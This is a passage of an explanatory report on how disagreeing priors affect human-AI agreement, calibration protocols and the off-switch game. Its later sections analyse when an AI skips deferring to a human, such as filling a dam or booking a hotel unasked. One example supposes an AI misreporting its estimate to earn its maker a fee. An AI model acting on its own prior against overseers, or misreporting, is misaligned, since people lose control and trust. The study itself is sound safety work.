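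In this report's own analysis, differing priors complicate this test. The martingale property concerns the agent's own expectations, so an observer with another prior can predict which way a perfect Bayesian will move. For example, the engineer expects the AI's 50% to fall to 35.6% after a vibration test. If a model's first answers are too close to 50%, good reasoning will tend to push the high ones up and the low ones down, making the slope positive without any mistake in updating. But such revisions should make forecasts more accurate, and He et al. found that larger violations went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests a real fault. Their evidence covers the models' own reasoning, not the models' responses to new outside evidence.

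*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work showing that models tend to revise their beliefs too little. It also describes a 2025 study by Imran and colleagues, who found that coherence with Bayes' rule rises with model size (a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count). In the pump example, suppose the AI treats each alarm as 2:1 evidence when it is really 4:1. After four alarms, the AI would be at 94.1% and the engineer, who started far lower, at 96.6%. The AI's odds would no longer stay at nine times the engineer's, so the reweighting identity could not describe the AI's choices with one fixed set of weights.

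Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns the user's tastes from their choices. One version of the model was trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another on the flights users actually preferred. On new cases, the Bayesian-trained version matched the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the other version 69%, while the original model did little better than chance. When the researchers altered the Bayesian-trained version's internal representation of the user's tastes, its recommendations usually changed to match.

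This task is narrow and has a known ideal answer, but for most questions of fact nobody has an ideal Bayesian for a model to imitate. The ideal Bayesian's early recommendations also depend heavily on its prior, so a model trained to imitate them learns the prior its designers chose as well as how to update.

### Four alarms in a row

Suppose the engineer and the AI both update correctly and agree that an alarm is 4:1 evidence of a crack. They repeat the vibration test, and the alarm sounds every time. The results are independent of each other given the state of the bearing.

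| Alarms so far | Engineer | AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 30.8% | 80% | 49 |
| 2 | 64% | 94.1% | 30 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 98.5% | 11 |
| 4 | 96.6% | 99.6% | 3 |

The gap in probability grows before it shrinks, although the AI's odds are nine times the engineer's in every row. A ninefold difference in odds produces the largest gap, 50 points, when one party is at 25% and the other at 75%, and a very small one when both are nearly certain. Someone who compared the engineer and the AI after only one alarm would conclude that evidence was making them disagree more.

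Neither party expects that on average. The AI expects a gap of 33 points after one test, and the engineer expects 26, because each expects only the other's belief to shift.

These forecasts illustrate the theorem that Kartik and colleagues call "information validates the prior". To state it for more than two states, put them in order, for example by the length of the crack, and suppose both priors give every state positive probability. The theorem has two ordering conditions:

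- The ratio of the AI's prior probability to the engineer's never falls as cracks get longer (or never rises).
- The test's signals can be ranked so that a higher signal always favours longer cracks over shorter ones.

Suppose the engineer's prior estimate of the length, m_E, is below the AI's, m_AI. Compare a strong test with a weak one, where adding noise to the strong test's results would reproduce the weak one's. Then the engineer's expectations of the AI's later estimate satisfy

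m_E ≤ expected after the strong test ≤ expected after the weak test ≤ m_AI

and the AI's expectations of the engineer's estimate move up toward m_AI in the same way. On average, the engineer never expects the AI to move past m_E, and the AI never expects the engineer to move past m_AI.

With two states, both conditions always hold. The AI's forecast of the engineer's belief rises from 16.7% after one test to 25.2% after two and 30.9% after three. A test that revealed the truth would raise it to 50%.

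With more states, the conditions matter. In an example constructed here, a crack may be 0, 1 or 2 millimetres long. The engineer gives these lengths probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, averaging 0.8, and the AI gives them 40%, 10% and 50%, averaging 1.1. The ratio of the AI's probability to the engineer's falls and then rises as length increases, which breaks the first condition. A test now reveals only whether the crack is 2 millimetres long. If it is, the AI's estimate rises to 2, and if it isn't, the estimate drops to 0.2. The engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that it isn't, and so expects the AI's estimate to average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56, a fall from 1.1 to well below the engineer's own 0.8.

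### When do opinions merge?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result on unlimited evidence in 1962. If neither party's prior gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each is certain that their forecasts of all future observations will converge as they keep watching the same events. This holds however much their priors otherwise differ.

The condition fails if the engineer gives a crack zero probability, since no number of alarms can raise that probability. It can also fail less visibly, as when someone is sure that the alarm sounds either exactly 80% or exactly 20% of the time. That person gives some probability to every finite record of alarms, but none to a long-run rate of 70%. If the true rate is 70%, their forecasts will never become accurate.

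The theorem also doesn't guarantee that beliefs converge quickly. An engineer who initially puts the probability of a cracked bearing at one in a million needs ten more alarms than silences to reach 50%. If the bearing is cracked, this takes about 17 tests on average, and some decisions allow only one test.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the result to repeated games, in which players learn how the others behave. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that these priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to a course of play that can really occur. The players' forecasts then become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium, even if they start with different priors.

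Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this to AI agents. Language models don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, so Kang models each agent as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent from its posterior and playing a best response to it. Compared with the best action given the whole posterior, this lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two such draws would differ, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. With a posterior split 90% to 10%, the loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. It disappears as evidence concentrates the posterior on hypotheses with the same best response. Kang proves that play eventually comes as close as desired to an equilibrium of the remaining game, with no special training.

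John Nachbar showed that players generally cannot both learn and respond optimally after every conceivable history. To avoid this problem, Kang's theorem follows work by Thomas Norman and requires accurate forecasts only along the path that play actually takes. It also excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors. Simulations of five repeated games with the model Qwen 3.5-27B were consistent with the theory.

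Two assumptions limit what this offers a human user. In the simulations, each agent could learn its opponent's strategy because that strategy was on the short list from which the agent picked its hypothesis. People who deal with an AI have no such list. Kang also assumes that models update as Bayesians and cites Falck and colleagues in support, but *From Drift to Coherence* and He and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models do not.

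### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers forecasts of what both parties will observe, but not hidden facts that the observations fail to settle. Shared experience may not remove disagreement about those facts. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz study two agents who see the same endless series of signals but are unsure how likely each signal is in each hidden state. If they consider every signal rate possible in every state, they will generally never agree about the state, even though they learn the signals' long-run frequency exactly.

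A simplified example constructed for this report shows why. The engineer and the AI each think there is a 1% chance that someone has wired the sensor backwards, so that its alarm goes off in 20% of tests on a cracked bearing and 80% of tests on a sound one. After thousands of tests, the alarm rate settles at 80%. Either the bearing is cracked and the sensor works, or the bearing is sound and the sensor is backwards. However many more tests they run, the evidence favours a crack by only 99:1, the odds that the sensor works. The engineer's confidence that the bearing is cracked therefore levels off at 91.7%, and the AI's at 99%.

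If the engineer instead puts the chance of backwards wiring at 20%, the whole record is only 4:1 evidence for a crack. The engineer's belief in a crack then stops at 30.8%, the same level a single alarm would produce if the engineer trusted the wiring. If the engineer puts the chance of backwards wiring at 60%, the record lowers the engineer's belief in a crack to 6.9% while raising the AI's to 99%. Yet the engineer and the AI both forecast that the alarm will sound in 80% of future tests, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires.

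In the wiring example, the gap vanishes as both parties' doubts shrink to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this depends on how quickly the agents' probabilities fall for rates further from the ones they expect. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the alarm rate is 80% for cracked bearings and 20% for sound ones, while the engineer is almost sure that the rates are 70% and 30%. An observed rate of 80% is 10 points above what the engineer expects if the bearing is cracked and 50 points above if it is sound. If the engineer's probabilities fall as fast as a normal distribution's, the likelihood of a 50-point miss relative to a 10-point miss shrinks to zero as the doubt does, and both parties end up certain of a crack. But if they fall with the square of the distance, the 50-point miss is only 25 times less likely, however small the doubt. The engineer's confidence in a crack then never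 exceeds 73.5%, while the AI approaches certainty.

More alarms from the same sensor cannot bring the engineer and the AI closer to agreement in any of these cases, but evidence about the sensor can. Testing the sensor on bearings already known to be cracked or intact would show how often the alarm goes off for each kind. The alarms already on record would then bring the engineer's and the AI's beliefs closer together.

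## Can a human and an AI talk until they agree?

An engineer and an AI who disagree can talk instead of running more tests. If they share a prior, in theory they will eventually agree by taking turns announcing their probabilities, without explaining their evidence. If their priors differ, the same conversation can end in a disagreement that both openly acknowledge.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. He modeled each party's knowledge as a partition of the possible states into groups called cells. Each party knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states in that cell apart.

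Suppose a bearing came from one of four production batches, and the maker used bad steel in batches 1 and 4, so all their bearings are defective. The AI knows the year of manufacture, which separates batches 1 and 2 from batches 3 and 4. The engineer can see whether the bearing has a blue seal, which only batch 4 has. Their partitions are:

- AI: {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- Engineer: {1, 2, 3} and {4}

A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout some set M that contains the true state and consists of whole cells of both parties. Suppose that throughout M the AI assigns event A probability a and the engineer assigns it probability e. In every AI cell inside M, A accounts for a fraction a of the cell's prior probability. Those cells make up M, so A accounts for the same fraction of M's prior probability, and a = p(A | M). The same reasoning with the engineer's cells gives e = p(A | M), so a =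 e.

With two priors, each step of the proof still holds, but it gives a = p_AI(A | M) and e = p_human(A | M). An open disagreement therefore equals the difference between the two priors' probabilities for A, given what is common knowledge.

### An exchange of announcements

People rarely have common knowledge of each other's probabilities at the start. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two parties can create it by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. If they share a prior and there are finitely many states, they reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

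Suppose the engineer and the AI both give each batch a 25% probability, and the bearing came from batch 1. The AI announces a 50% chance that the bearing is defective. It would have announced 50% in either year, so the engineer learns nothing. The engineer sees no blue seal and announces 33.3%. With a seal, the engineer would have announced 100%, so the AI now knows that the engineer saw none. The AI announces 50% again. If the bearing had come from the later year, only batch 3 would have been left and the AI would have announced 0%. The engineer therefore rules out batch 3 and moves to 50%.

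Now suppose the engineer's prior is 10% for batch 1 and 30% for each of the others, while the AI's stays at 25% for each batch. Both priors are common knowledge.

| Announcement | With a common prior | With differing priors |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| AI | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer | 50% | 25% |
| AI, from then on | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer, from then on | 50% | 25% |

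The announcements carry the same information in both columns, and at the end both parties know the batch is 1 or 2. The AI thinks the two are equally likely, while the engineer thinks batch 2 is three times as likely as batch 1. Each can now predict every number the other will announce, so further talk won't change either party's probabilities.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two parties with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states, before their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, to agree within 10 percentage points with probability 95%, they need at most 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 messages. Aaronson had suspected that real people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long, but his proof showed otherwise.

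The proof tracks the square of the current estimate, averaged over the prior. When the listener's next estimate differs from the number just announced, this average rises by the mean squared difference. In the batch example with a common prior, the average goes from 1/4 for the AI's first announcement to 1/3 for the engineer's reply and 3/8 for the AI's second announcement, where it stays. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the estimates can differ this much at most 1/(δε²) times.

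The messages can also be short, with each party announcing only whether its estimate is high, low or medium compared with that of an imaginary listener who shares the prior and hears only the conversation. This multiplies the bound by a constant. Taking turns isn't always the fastest method. Aaronson constructs a case in which it takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while another protocol needs two. Some cases require at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits under any protocol.

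The step where the average rises depends on the common prior. It requires the listener's new estimates to average to the announced number across all the cases in which the speaker would have announced it. This fails at the end of the differing-priors conversation, where the AI announces 50% and the engineer stays at 25% in every such case. Aaronson states a stronger version, in which a speaker, given everything the speaker knows, should expect the listener to move to the announced number on average. The batch example contradicts this even with a common prior, because the AI knows that the engineer will reply 33.3% to its first 50%. The bound depends only on the weaker version, which holds in that example, since ¾ × 33.3% + ¼ × 100% = 50%.

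The shared prior also determines the probability of agreement, 1 − δ. Aaronson acknowledges that the theorem establishes only that both parties, before they talk, expect to reach agreement with that probability. If their shared prior doesn't match reality, the conversation may fail more often.

### Starting without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how long N agents, some human and some AI, need to agree on M tasks. Each task has up to D states and a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Two agents agree on a task if, with probability above 1 − δ, their expectations of this function differ by at most ε. Each agent forms its expectation from its own prior and information.

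Nayebi measures disagreement by the prior distance, ν, the smallest total change in probabilities that would give the agents a common prior. For two agents with one definite prior each, it is

ν = Σ |p_AI(s) − p_human(s)|

The engineer and the AI who start at 10% and 50% have a prior distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. In the batch example, the distance is 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.3.

The main theorem states that the agents agree after a number of messages of the order of

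MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one task, the bound is D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term covers finding a common prior, and the second covers an Aaronson-style conversation once the agents have one. Coarse messages such as "high", "medium" and "low" give the same bound.

Three lower bounds state how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case:

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, at least of the order of |
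|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave beliefs no further apart than the priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first establish a common prior, using messages that shift likelihoods only gradually | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Nayebi concludes that trying to give AI systems every human value would be intractable, because the work required grows with the number of tasks, and recommends agreeing on a short list. The first bound holds even when priors are the same, since Nayebi proves it in the 2025 version of the paper with a case in which all the agents share a uniform prior. Differing priors add little to the second bound, where ν is at most 1, and add a lot only to the third.

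### What "finding a common prior" means

The lemma behind the D term lets Nayebi drop the assumption of a common prior. The agents announce their expectations and refine their partitions with what they learn. After each round, a program checks whether any single distribution could have produced all their current beliefs. If so, the agents condition on that distribution and continue as if they had always shared it. Otherwise they keep talking. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, and Nayebi argues that some agent's partition must split within every N messages or so while the agents disagree. Since each of the N agents has a partition, this gives the N²D term.

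In an example constructed for this report, a bearing is sound, worn or cracked. An engineer can hear whether it is cracked, and an AI's sensor detects whether it is sound.

| | Sound | Worn | Cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AI's prior | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Constructed common prior | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% |

An engineer who hears no crack gives "sound" and "worn" odds of 2:1. An AI that detects damage gives "worn" and "cracked" odds of 1:3. The constructed prior weights "sound", "worn" and "cracked" 2:1:3, which fits both, so it reproduces every belief that either party could now hold. Neither has to change its current beliefs, and both will later update as they would under their own priors. When they agree, they agree in Aumann's sense, with each believing the number it announces.

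The constructed prior, however, gives a crack a 50% probability, while the engineer started at 10% and the AI at 60%. The second stage uses Aaronson's theorem, which calculates the guaranteed chance of success, 1 − δ, from the common prior. Here the constructed prior serves as the common prior, so neither the engineer nor the AI may have accepted that chance as correct beforehand.

A more serious problem, also worked out here, is that the lemma fails in the simplest case of differing priors. Its proof assumes that agents who disagree will eventually surprise each other. Aumann's theorem guarantees this only when they share a prior, because then parties who can predict each other's announcements must already agree. If an engineer puts the probability of a crack at 10%, an AI puts it at 50%, and neither has private information, they can predict each other perfectly, so no partition ever splits.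 A common prior would have to give a crack both probabilities, so the program searches forever without finding one. The batch conversation gets stuck in the same way, because the only distributions that fit both parties' final beliefs give batches 1 and 2 zero probability, although both parties know that the batch is one of those two.

The result can be recovered for tasks where the parties' combined evidence identifies the state, because they can then tell each other everything and agree whatever their priors. But this may take far fewer messages than D. If each party holds ten yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible combinations, but reading out all the facts takes only 20 bits. The third lower bound doesn't rule this out, because a plain report such as "I heard an alarm" excludes some states at once instead of shifting likelihoods gradually.

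Alternatively, someone could instruct the engineer and the AI to reason from a compromise prior of, say, 30%. They would then announce the same number immediately, but neither would believe it. This also wouldn't meet Nayebi's criterion for agreement, which uses each agent's actual prior.

Agreement can take even longer when agents have limited computation. Nayebi also shows that if agents learn about each other's priors by drawing samples from them, detecting a difference of ν can take at least on the order of 1/ν samples. A disagreement confined to a one-in-a-million failure could therefore take around a million samples to notice. Even with a common prior and very loose standards for agreement, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of computing steps for two agents who imitate perfect Bayesians exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

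### How far apart can they openly remain?

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman, 2007) gives an exact answer for two parties, using the alternating expectations from Samet's test for a common prior. It shows that the two limits in that test come from a pair of distributions, one a possible prior for the first party and the other a possible prior for the second. Each party's distribution can be calculated from the other's by keeping the probabilities the other's gives to that party's cells and filling in that party's own beliefs within each cell. Hellman calls this pair balanced.

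Suppose the two balanced priors give expectations of some quantity that differ by ε. If both parties' actual expectations are common knowledge, those expectations also differ by exactly ε. If it is common knowledge only that one party's expectation is at least as high as the other's, the gap can't be commonly known to exceed ε. As the balanced priors approach each other, ε shrinks to zero and the result reduces to Aumann's theorem.

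In the pump example where only the AI hears the alarm, the two limits were 10% and 35.6%, so ε is 25.6 percentage points, although the original priors were 40 points apart. Both parties know that the AI's probability is above the engineer's 10%, but they can't have common knowledge that it is more than 25.6 points above, because the AI might have heard silence, which would put its probability at only 20%.

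Different priors may also never produce open disagreement about a particular question. If two parties have no private information and both assign a total of 50% to batches 1 and 4, but split it differently between the two, they still agree on the probability that the bearing is defective.

Hellman also finds that common priors are extremely rare among possible combinations of beliefs, except when the two parties have, in total, one more cell than there are states. The example of the sound, worn or cracked bearing meets this condition, with 2 + 2 cells and 3 states. The example of the engineer and AI with no private information does not, because it has only 1 + 1 cells for 2 states.

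Other work relaxes the assumption of common knowledge instead of the common prior. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) generalises Aumann's theorem to parties who have only approximate common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and bounds how far apart those posteriors can be. Small departures from common knowledge therefore need not prevent approximate agreement.

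### Calibration in place of a shared prior

A more practical approach starts from the parties' track records. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a human and an AI who discuss a new case every day, such as a patient or a bearing, and then see the outcome. The protocol requires calibration, meaning that forecasts match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster says 30% on many days, the event happens on 30% of them.

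The exact condition, conversation calibration, is a little stronger. On the days when the AI says 40% just after the engineer says 20%, the event must happen 40% of the time. The same must hold for every pair of numbers in every round of conversation, and for the engineer's replies to the AI. If both meet this condition, then over enough days they agree within ε after about 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days.

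This matches Aaronson's bound, and the proof is similar but uses outcomes in place of the prior. If a calibrated party replies with a forecast more than ε away from the previous one, the actual frequency on such days matches the reply, so the reply's average squared error is lower by more than ε². Squared error can't fall below zero, so disagreements this large can happen only a limited number of times.

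The permanent disagreement in the batch example couldn't persist here. Suppose the engineer and the AI assess many bearings from batches 1 and 2, and the engineer always ends with a 25% probability of a defect and the AI with 50%. If 40% of these bearings turn out to be defective, neither is calibrated, and no other defect rate could make both calibrated.

Collina and colleagues show how to make any AI model satisfy the condition without altering its first forecast of the day. The human has to satisfy it too, and no algorithm can ensure that. The guarantee may also require a very long record. A number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³) is sufficient, which for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is 8 billion, before any constant factor. The parties must also observe the outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a single decision about a ten-year economic policy.

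For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues again assume a common prior. They show that a Bayesian is conversation-calibrated if its prior is the true distribution of the cases. An engineer and an AI with different priors can't both meet this condition.

In another version of the protocol, each party names only the action it thinks best for the human, whose utility function both know. They agree when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. This takes about 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. The parties can also agree on an action while their beliefs differ widely. After one alarm, the engineer at 30.8% and the AI at 80% would both replace the bearing, so they would already agree.

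### Why a common prior may not be enough

Even two parties with the same prior can openly disagree, as Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's proof uses four further assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge:

- which prior the parties share
- that each updates by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it
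- that each updates only on truths.

Lederman constructs cases in which the parties share a prior and update correctly on true evidence, but one of these facts isn't common knowledge. The parties then have common knowledge of their posteriors and still disagree.

An example constructed for this report weakens the first assumption. The engineer and the AI both start at 50%, and only the AI hears an alarm, so it announces 80%. But the engineer doesn't know the AI's prior, and thinks it equally likely to have been 50% or 94.1%, whether the bearing is cracked or sound. An AI that started at 94.1% and heard no alarm would also announce 80%. The engineer therefore considers the announcement equally likely in either state of the bearing, and stays at 50%. The AI can work this out, so they now have common knowledge that one is at 80% and the other at 50%, although they started with the same prior.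 The disagreement would end if the AI said it had heard an alarm.

Lederman points out that the usual argument for a common prior supports at most the claim that rational people share one, not that they know which one it is. This distinction matters with an AI because a person usually can't inspect a model's prior, and rewording a question may change it. A person also can't assume that the model updates by Bayes' rule, since experiments testing this have had mixed results.

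### Honesty and accuracy

All these protocols assume that the parties report their estimates honestly. In the common-prior version of the batch example, suppose the true batch is 3. After the engineer announces 33.3%, an honest AI would announce 0%. But an AI whose maker earns a fee on each replacement could announce 50%, and the engineer would move to 50% and replace a sound bearing. Protecting against such an AI requires other theorems, including those about competition between AI systems.

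Honest agreement can also be worthless. Aaronson notes that two parties who ignored their evidence and both guessed ½ would agree before anyone sent a message. Perfect Bayesians with a common prior can do little better. Suppose the engineer reads one gauge and the AI reads another, and the bearing is defective exactly when the readings match. Each gauge is equally likely to show high or low, independently of the other. Each party's own reading leaves the probability of a defect at 50%, so they agree immediately, although they would have learned the answer by comparing readings. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore separates the question of when an agreed estimate is close to correct from the question of how quickly people agree.

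The calibration protocol still helps here because it scores forecasts against outcomes. Given enough days of data, each round reached by at least a fraction δ of conversations lowers the average squared error by about ε²δ, measured from the better of the two parties' opening forecasts. This guarantees that the engineer and the AI improve on their opening forecasts, but not that they make full use of what they know between them.

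## Will an AI that disagrees about the facts let itself be switched off?

If an engineer and an AI still disagree after telling each other everything they know, one of them has to decide. Designers often want the engineer to decide, which requires an AI that leaves its off switch alone. The off-switch game gives conditions under which an AI would choose to do this because deferring serves its own goal. A disagreement about the facts can remove that incentive, even if the AI wants exactly what the engineer wants.

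### Why an uncertain AI defers

The AI moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve or block it. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The AI wants to maximise value for the human but is unsure what U is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the AI never loses by deferring to a rational human, meaning one who blocks the action exactly when U is negative.

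To see why, split the AI's expectation of U into two parts. G is the probability that U is positive times its average value in that case. L is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. The AI then expects:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | G − L |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer | G |

Deferring is better than acting by L and better than switching off by G, and neither L nor G can be negative. If the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly best.

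*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Then G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Rob expects 10 from booking and 18 from asking first.

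The theorem doesn't require a common prior, since only the AI's beliefs matter, but the AI must be certain that the human knows whether U is positive. That assumption may be reasonable when U depends on Alice's taste in hotels, but it is less reasonable when U depends on whether a dam will hold, which Alice may not know either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their reasoning to a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent with prior p must choose an action f, and can first learn which of several pieces of evidence E is true. Good's theorem states that

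Σ p(E) · max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f]

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is at least as large because the agent could ignore the evidence and take the same action it would take now, which would give exactly the value on the right, and choosing the best action after each piece of evidence can't do worse than that.

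Here a single agent uses the same prior to weight the evidence and then to choose an action. When an AI defers, it uses its own prior to weight the evidence, but the human chooses the action. The inequality still holds if they share a prior and the human has all of the AI's evidence, but it may fail if their priors differ. With a shared prior, the human chooses what the AI would have chosen with the human's evidence.

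### A dam they disagree about

Suppose an engineer and an AI manage a dam. Filling the reservoir is worth +10 if the dam is sound and −20 if it isn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Both accept these values, so the AI knows the engineer's utility function exactly. Filling is worthwhile if the dam has more than a 2/3 chance of being sound.

The engineer's prior for "sound" is 50%, so the engineer expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 from filling the reservoir. The AI's prior is 90%, so it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the AI proposes filling the reservoir, the engineer will block it. The AI expects 0 from deferring and 7 from acting, so it fills the reservoir without asking.

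Now give the engineer a private inspection that returns the right answer with probability x, whether or not the dam is sound. An engineer who starts at 50% believes "sound" with probability x after a good result, and so approves only if the result is good and x is above 2/3. For an inspection at least that accurate, the AI expects deferring to be worth

0.9 · x · 10 − 0.1 · (1 − x) · 20 = 11x − 2

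This exceeds 7 only if x is above 9/11, or 81.8%.

If the AI and the engineer share a prior of 50%, the AI loses nothing by deferring. Both expect −5 from filling the reservoir and 0 from doing nothing, while deferring is worth 15x − 10 if the inspection's accuracy, x, is high enough to persuade the engineer, and 0 if it isn't. The AI also loses nothing by deferring if they share a prior of 90%. The engineer would then ignore an inspection less than 81.8% accurate and fill the reservoir anyway, but would follow a more accurate one, just as the AI would.

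Acting and deferring lead to different outcomes only when the engineer blocks the action, so the AI prefers to defer only if it, too, would want to stop after a bad inspection. That requires the inspection to be more than 81.8% accurate. If it is 80% accurate, a bad result lowers the AI's odds from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69.2%. This is still above 2/3, the probability at which acting breaks even, so the AI would rather act. It expects to gain 7 − 6.8 = 0.2 by not asking. The engineer expects 2 if asked and −5 if the AI acts alone, a loss of 7.

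A more confident AI requires a more accurate inspection. The engineer's prior stays at 50% throughout:

| AI's prior for "sound" | AI expects from acting | Accuracy must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 7 | 81.8% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 99.8% |

The AI's confidence sets the limit in every row except the top one, where the engineer's caution sets it because the engineer would never approve after a less accurate inspection.

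### How many mistakes will the AI tolerate?

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives a general rule for humans who sometimes choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had analysed such humans by assuming that the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution and that people err less often when more is at stake. The later analysis needs neither assumption. Let r₊ be the probability that the human approves a good action and r₋ the probability that the human blocks a bad one. In the notation used above, deferring is worth

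r₊ · G − (1 − r₋) · L

The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but its proof has the correct term. Deferring is at least as good as acting when (1 − r₊) · G ≤ r₋ · L, that is, when the value lost because the human would block good actions is no greater than the harm avoided because the human would stop bad ones.

That model treats a human who makes a mistake as a rational player with the opposite utility function. If the priors differ, the AI can mistake disagreement for irrationality. Without an inspection, the engineer always blocks, so r₊ is 0 and r₋ is 1. The AI assigns a 90% probability to the dam being sound, and if it is sound, blocking is what someone who wanted the worse outcome would do. But the engineer is reasoning correctly from a prior of 50%.

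If the human errs equally often in both directions, with probability ε, the AI prefers deferring to acting only if ε is below L/(G + L). For the dam, G is 9 and L is 2, so the limit is 2/11, or 18.2%. The limit can be far lower. In another version of the hotel example, Neth makes Rob 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, with its value to her anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer misleads with probability ε, asking is worth

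0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Once the chance ε that Alice's answer misleads Rob exceeds about 1.2%, he books without asking her. Her answer might mislead him because he misheard her, she lied, or she doesn't know what she wants. For any positive error rate, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

Rob still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem here, but the theorem only gives it a reason to listen to Alice, not to obey her. If ε is 2%, asking Alice and then obeying her is worth 39.7. Asking and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book even if Alice said no. Similarly, in the dam example, an AI with a prior of 90% would lose nothing by reading an 80%-accurate inspection report, as long as it could then ignore the report.

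If human answers can mislead, whether an AI defers depends on its prior, and Neth thinks a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. That would undermine the off-switch game's appeal to researchers, who liked it because an AI unsure about its goals would defer, so they seemed not to need to specify those goals correctly in advance.

Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning. Some decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes or allow imprecise probabilities can recommend avoiding free information. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can require an infeasible amount of computation, so a sophisticated AI may reasonably doubt that it will always update this way. These problems could arise even if the human and the AI shared a prior.

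### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

An AI may also refuse to defer because it has better information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a human and an AI who share a prior and a payoff but make different observations. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

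| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The AI can raise the average to 7/4 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. A person who receives a request then knows that the code is new.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer, without lowering the expected payoff, if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the human the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then asks about only one of the two types of code instead of both. Adding one more message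 that the AI can send can also reduce deference, even from always to almost never.

Full communication solves the problem if the human and the AI share a prior. Once the AI has reported everything it has observed, the human knows at least as much as it does, so the AI can always defer. In the file example, the human would then run only the code that matches the operating system, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

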